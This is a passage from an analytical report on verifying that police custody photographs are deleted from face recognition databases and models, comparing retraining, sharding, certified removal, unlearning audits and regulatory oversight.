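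The supplier needs a lineage record to act on the message. For each photograph, the record would hold the police reference number, a hash of the file, the retention date, and every dataset and model that used it. The supplier has to create this record before training. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, a 2024 paper on generative AI, explains why it is hard to reconstruct later. Developers rarely organise training data by the person it relates to, and the tools that search for someone's images make mistakes. It may also be unclear whether a request covers family photographs or pictures with the person in the background. Custody images are easier to handle because each shows one person and comes with a reference number.

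The log would itself contain data about Tarrant, so once the supplier has removed his photograph, the supplier could keep only the hash and the date of removal in the log. An auditor could still check that a later training set excludes the file, but the log would no longer name him.

Police could ask for much of this before they buy. *Guidelines for Media Sanitization* (Chandramouli and Hibbard, 2025) advises US federal agencies on erasing storage devices. The July draft, which NIST followed with a final version in September, describes a "statement of volatility" that a buyer can request from a manufacturer. The statement documents where a device holds data, so the buyer can choose equipment that is easy to erase. A face software supplier could provide a similar statement describing its training data and its method for removing a record.

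The list of copies should cover gallery templates, backups, test sets, training vectors, compressed versions, and any later model that started from the first model's parameters. According to the ICO's guidance for law enforcement bodies, *The right to erasure and the right to restriction*, a police force that erases personal data must already tell any third party to which it disclosed the data, and the third party must then erase its copy.

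When an organisation hires a company to destroy records, the ICO expects the contract to include a right to audit, and expects a member of the organisation's staff to check that destruction certificates match what was sent. A supplier's letter saying it has deleted "all images" would fail that check. A list of hashes would let police compare the supplier's deletions with their own.

### Deadlines and data put "beyond use"

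Police must respond to an erasure request within one calendar month. A supplier can delete files that quickly but may not be able to retrain a model every month. The standard could set a one-month deadline for files and a longer one for models, such as the next scheduled retraining or twelve months, whichever comes first. The supplier should have to deliver its evidence by the same deadline. *Towards Verifiable Federated Unlearning* (2025), which deals with models that several parties train without pooling their data, defines timely unlearning to include delivering the evidence.

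The ICO has a concept for the period in between. If deletion is not technically possible, an organisation should at least put the data "beyond use". The ICO set conditions for this in 2012, and one of its examples closely resembles a trained model. A court orders an organisation to delete one person's information, but the organisation cannot do so without deleting other people's information in the same batch. Gold (2012), in *New ICO guidance on deleting personal data*, lists four conditions, and a face model in daily use has trouble with each of them:

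- The organisation cannot or will not use the data to inform a decision about anyone. A face model computes every template with parameters that the photograph altered, so every search uses whatever influence remains.
- It gives no other organisation access to the data. A supplier sells its model to police forces and other customers.
- It protects the data with appropriate security. The supplier controls its own training file but not the copies that customers have installed.
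- It commits to deleting the data permanently if that becomes possible. Retraining is already possible, though expensive.

A supplier could meet these conditions for a withdrawn model in locked storage, such as an old version that police preserve as evidence. The "beyond use" concept also suits backups, which the ICO allows organisations to keep until an established schedule overwrites them, provided nobody uses them for anything else. A supplier that keeps selling the model should not be able to rely on it.

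### What disk erasure has in common with unlearning

Chandramouli and Hibbard define sanitisation as making access to data "infeasible for a given level of effort". Like certified removal, sanitisation in this sense limits what someone can recover without guaranteeing that nothing is left.

Verification establishes that the erasing technique finished successfully, while validation establishes that it effectively removed the data. If a shredder runs normally but leaves pieces of an optical disc 50% larger than the organisation permits, the job passes verification but fails validation. Wiping a solid-state drive with a magnet has the same problem, because the drive does not store data magnetically. For a model, a log showing that the supplier ran an unlearning method provides only verification. Validation requires a comparison with a retrained model.

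Chandramouli and Hibbard do not think organisations normally need to sample a device's contents after erasing it. That is reasonable where engineers understand the device and the erasing tool reports errors. Unlearning methods for neural networks do not yet deserve the same trust, since audits of many have found strong traces of the data they were meant to remove.

The closest parallel to unlearning is partial erasure, which means wiping part of a drive and keeping the rest. Chandramouli and Hibbard prefer erasing the entire device because sensitive data may have spilled into other areas, and because manufacturers' erase commands typically cover the whole drive. They accept partial erasure when the alternative is no erasure, such as when a data centre needs to remove one customer's files from a shared drive. In a neural network, this kind of spill is normal because each photograph affects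 practically every parameter. By the same reasoning, an unlearning standard should favour replacing the model and treat approximate unlearning as a fallback.

Some drives make partial erasure reliable by encrypting each section with a separate key. Destroying one key makes that section unreadable and leaves the others intact, but this erases the data only if no other section holds a copy. Sharded training also requires separating the data in advance, and deletion likewise fails if another shard contains a copy of the photograph.

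### What a sample of 3,000 records can prove

Suppose police report that they have deleted the custody images of three million people, one image each. An auditor picks 3,000 people at random from the list of those due for deletion, searches the databases for their images, and finds none. If a share p of the images remained, the chance of missing them all in a sample of n would be about:

(1 − p)^n

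The auditor finds the value of p that makes this chance 5%. With n = 3,000, p is 0.0998%, or roughly 3 divided by the sample size. The auditor can therefore say with 95% confidence that fewer than about 0.1% of the images remain, which is still up to 3,000 among three million people.

| Records sampled, none found | Largest share that could remain | Largest number among three million |
|---|---|---|
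| 300 | 1% | 30,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 3,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 300 |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 28 |

The auditor would have to check 2.85 million records to rule out even one remaining image with the same confidence. If the sample of 3,000 turned up one image, the upper limit on remaining images would rise to about 4,700.

These figures assume that the list is complete and that the search would find an image filed under another name. Police cannot yet produce the list for custody images. A clean sample also gives Tarrant little assurance about his own photograph, but staff can look up the photograph directly.

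### Why no such count exists for a model

Lin and colleagues contrast databases, where a query can establish whether a record remains, with unlearned models, where an auditor can only estimate whether a photograph still has an influence. A model's parameters contain no separate records to sample. A photograph's influence is also a matter of degree, so "still there" has no clear meaning.

An auditor could run a membership test on the same 3,000 photographs and count the positive results. Suppose the test wrongly flags 1% of photographs that a model never saw and correctly flags 5% of those it did see. If a share q of the photographs were still fully in the model, the expected number of flags would be:

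3,000 × (0.01 + 0.04q)

A model retrained without the photographs would produce about 30 flags, and a model that had unlearned none of them would produce about 150. If the auditor counts exactly 30, up to 9% of the photographs could still be in the model, allowing for chance at the same 95% level. That is about 267,000 of the three million, nearly 90 times the limit for the database. If partial unlearning had weakened the traces so that the test flagged only 3% of the photographs still in the model, the 9% figure would double to about 18%.

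Sun, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *SMI*, prove that unlearned examples occupy different positions in a model's internal representation from examples it never saw. An unlearned photograph can therefore pass a membership test without resembling one the model was never trained on, so a negative result does not prove removal, and audits that rely on it are systematically too optimistic. Their alternative estimates the proportion of unlearned examples that resemble unseen ones and gives a range for its reliability, without training reference models. This is the closest thing to a count, although it only estimates resemblance.

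Counting the inputs is the better substitute. If a supplier retrains, the auditor can look for the 3,000 hashes in the list of training files. The database arithmetic then applies again, and a computer can just as easily check all three million. The auditor must still search for near-copies, and needs a replayed log or a cryptographic proof to confirm that the supplier trained on the listed files and nothing else.

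Where the supplier has not retrained, the standard needs a limit on detection. Lin and colleagues restate certified removal in terms of an auditor's two possible errors. For any test, two conditions must hold:

false alarm rate + e^ε × missed detection rate ≥ 1 − δ

e^ε × false alarm rate + missed detection rate ≥ 1 − δ

With ε = 0.1, a negligible δ and a 5% false alarm rate, the missed detection rate must be at least 94.5%. A regulator could therefore require that no test with a 5% false alarm rate detect the deleted photographs more than 5.5% of the time.

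### Testing the method before relying on it

Forensic science in England and Wales already has rules for deciding whether a method works. Under the Forensic Science Regulator's *Code of Practice* (2025), a laboratory or police unit must set its acceptance criteria before it validates a method. A method that misses any of them fails. The laboratory or unit may change the method and validate it again, but may not adjust it during the validation. It should also consider whether reusing the same test data would tune the method to those data.

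An unlearning standard could adopt these rules. Before a supplier uses a method on police records, the overseer would set a maximum ε, the size of the forget sets and the accuracy the model must keep. The supplier would then unlearn test photographs from its own type of model, and an auditor would compare the results with freshly retrained models. Retraining several models is expensive, but the supplier could rely on the result for many later deletions.

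However, the result cannot cover every model. Sarmasarkar and colleagues tested gradient ascent followed by ordinary training on the remaining data. The minimum ε was 0.17 for a model trained on Shakespeare's text and at least 79.5 for a model trained on small images. An auditor who had seen only the first result would have approved a method that failed badly on images. The forensic code offers a rule for rechecking, under which a rarely used method outside a unit's accreditation needs fresh verification if the unit last used it more than twelve months ago or has changed any component.

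Mathematical certificates should be tested too. Sarmasarkar and colleagues audited a method based on a Newton step whose guarantee holds only for a bowl-shaped loss. On a neural network, which breaks that condition, the minimum ε was 142.5, higher than for any method without a certificate. The supplier should have to list the assumptions behind its proof and show that its model satisfies them.

Passing the audit is weaker evidence than failing it. The noisy method from Koloskova and colleagues scored near zero on the audit even when its settings allowed an ε of 100,000, which would guarantee nothing. Either the method removes far more than its proof shows or the audit is too weak to detect what remains. The standard should therefore treat a failed audit as grounds to reject a supplier's claim, but require a proof or a verified training log to establish one.

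An auditor would use the same models to check the retained data. They would compare the unlearned model's accuracy for everyone else with the retrained model's, including separate false match rates by sex, age and ethnicity, and repeat the membership tests on people who stayed in the training set. The Home Office could have found its error before the January 2021 run if it had tried its deletion code on a copy of the databases and checked which records survived.

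### The overseer and the sanction

An overseer needs access that the supplier cannot withdraw. The forensic code requires a forensic unit to sign a waiver allowing UKAS, the accreditation service that inspects it, to share relevant information with the Forensic Science Regulator. Each unit also names a senior person who answers for its compliance. The regulator can demand documents during an investigation, issue compliance notices and ask a court for an injunction. Police contracts could give an auditor similar access to a supplier's logs, training lists and internal model layers.

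This system does not currently cover deletion. The code excludes the management of forensic databases, which it defines to include "Retention/destruction of data". A laboratory must therefore meet the code when it derives Tarrant's DNA profile, but the code has no requirements for later deleting that profile from the national database. The regulator that the government promised in November 2026 could fill this gap.

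Forensic practitioners also sign a declaration in their reports. The Forensic Science Regulator's *Declarations of compliance and non-compliance with the code of practice* includes a version that begins "I have not complied", followed by details of the failure and the steps taken to reduce the risk. A supplier's deletion statement should have this option, so that a company can report that it has removed a photograph from its current model but not from an older one.

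Accreditation can also penalise a missed deadline without a court case. UKAS announced that fingerprint comparison units that had not moved to the new code by 2 October 2026 would lose their accreditation to it for that work. A face model that still contained overdue records after the deadline could lose approval for police searches until the supplier proved removal. This would hurt suppliers more reliably than a fine that a regulator might never impose. Forces would need a second approved model to continue face searches if the first lost approval.

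The existing ban on using DNA that is overdue for deletion is a poor template here. If a similar ban covered every match made by a model that still contained one overdue photograph, it could exclude evidence from thousands of unrelated cases.

### How the options compare

| Option | Does it remove the influence? | What an outsider can check | Main drawback | Meets the standard? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
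| Full retraining | yes | input list and training log | repeats all the computation | yes, if logged |
| Sharded training | yes | input list and log for the affected shard | less accurate, and the supplier must set it up in advance | yes, if logged |
| Certified removal | up to a proved limit | proof and its assumptions | severe accuracy loss in large networks | yes for a low ε, but not yet practical for face models |
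| Approximate unlearning | unknown | tests that can only expose failure | some methods leave strong traces | no |
| Output filters | no | responses to queries | the operator must keep data about the person | no |
| Deleting the model | yes | list of copies and confirmation from each holder | ends the use of a working product | yes, if the list is complete |
| Never training on such records | nothing to remove | input list | less varied training data | yes |

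Output filters have the best claim to legal precedent among the options that fail. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* notes that in 2019 the EU's highest court required Google to remove certain links from search results but not necessarily to delete the underlying information. However, a filter may force the operator to keep the information it must hide, as a filter for Tarrant's face would. Facebook, for example, once asked people to upload their intimate images so that it could recognise and block them. Tarrant also complains that police kept a record they had to destroy, and hiding the results does not change that.

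The best choice depends on when the supplier learns that a photograph must be deleted. Most people in Tarrant's position have a case outcome within months, so a supplier can leave their photographs out of training until police confirm that the photographs may be kept. Sharding is useful for people whose right to deletion may arise years later, such as convicted people who obtain a review. If a supplier has already trained one model on a whole police collection, the only dependable remedy is to retrain the model fully or delete it, because the forget set would be too large for the other methods.

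Approximate unlearning could still have a temporary role. Chandramouli and Hibbard's argument for partial erasure applies when a supplier would otherwise do nothing until it next retrained its model. Even then, the supplier would first have to show that the update did not harm other people's results or make the deleted photographs easier to detect.

### Objections

The standard can apply even though a model does not store records, a fact many engineers would cite against the whole analogy. Because of that fact, nobody can count leftover records, so the standard depends on whether someone can distinguish the model from one trained without the photographs. A supplier whose model passes that test has no further duty. Police law has also moved beyond the stored original, since the 2012 Act covers DNA profiles as well as the samples they come from.

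A harder version of this objection is that unlearning may do little for the person. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* points out that removing someone's data does not stop a model from producing information about them. Even after perfect retraining, a face model may recognise Tarrant as well as before. He still gains two things: police and their supplier no longer benefit from a photograph they had no right to keep, and nobody can use the model to learn of his arrest. For one photograph in a very large model, the second gain may be too small to measure.

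One objection is that retraining a commercial model to remove a trace nobody can detect would be a poor use of money, and that the Act's retention rules already accept limits on what deletion must achieve. A supplier that retrains periodically can spread the cost by removing every overdue photograph in one run, so the extra work is mainly keeping the lineage record and filtering the input list. Chandramouli and Hibbard similarly let organisations match the detail of an erasure certificate to the sensitivity of the data. The twelve-month limit would impose a real cost on a supplier that never planned to retrain. That cost is harder to justify for one photograph than for several million, and Parliament might reasonably set a minimum number of overdue records before the limit applied.

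A strict rule need not prevent useful testing for bias, though police and equality campaigners may worry that it would. Testing on custody images leaves a model's parameters unchanged, so police can delete a photograph from a test set as they would from any other collection. If a laboratory runs the supplier's software, the supplier never needs the photographs. The forensic code already allows units to use casework data to develop or validate a method if they get permission from those responsible, include the use in the risk assessment and inform the accountable senior person.

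Deletions would shrink the test set. Losing a quarter of the photographs would widen the margin of error by roughly 15%, if the margin varies inversely with the square root of the number of photographs. Police could add newer images that they may lawfully keep and run both the old and new software on the revised set to keep the comparison fair.

Training a model to be less biased is the harder case, because it changes the parameters. A supplier with too few faces from some groups might get better results from custody images than from any other source. The standard would let the supplier use photographs of people who consented, or of convicted people whose images police may keep, but these may not match the population that police cameras film. The model could therefore be less accurate for under-represented groups, and no published experiment has measured by how much.
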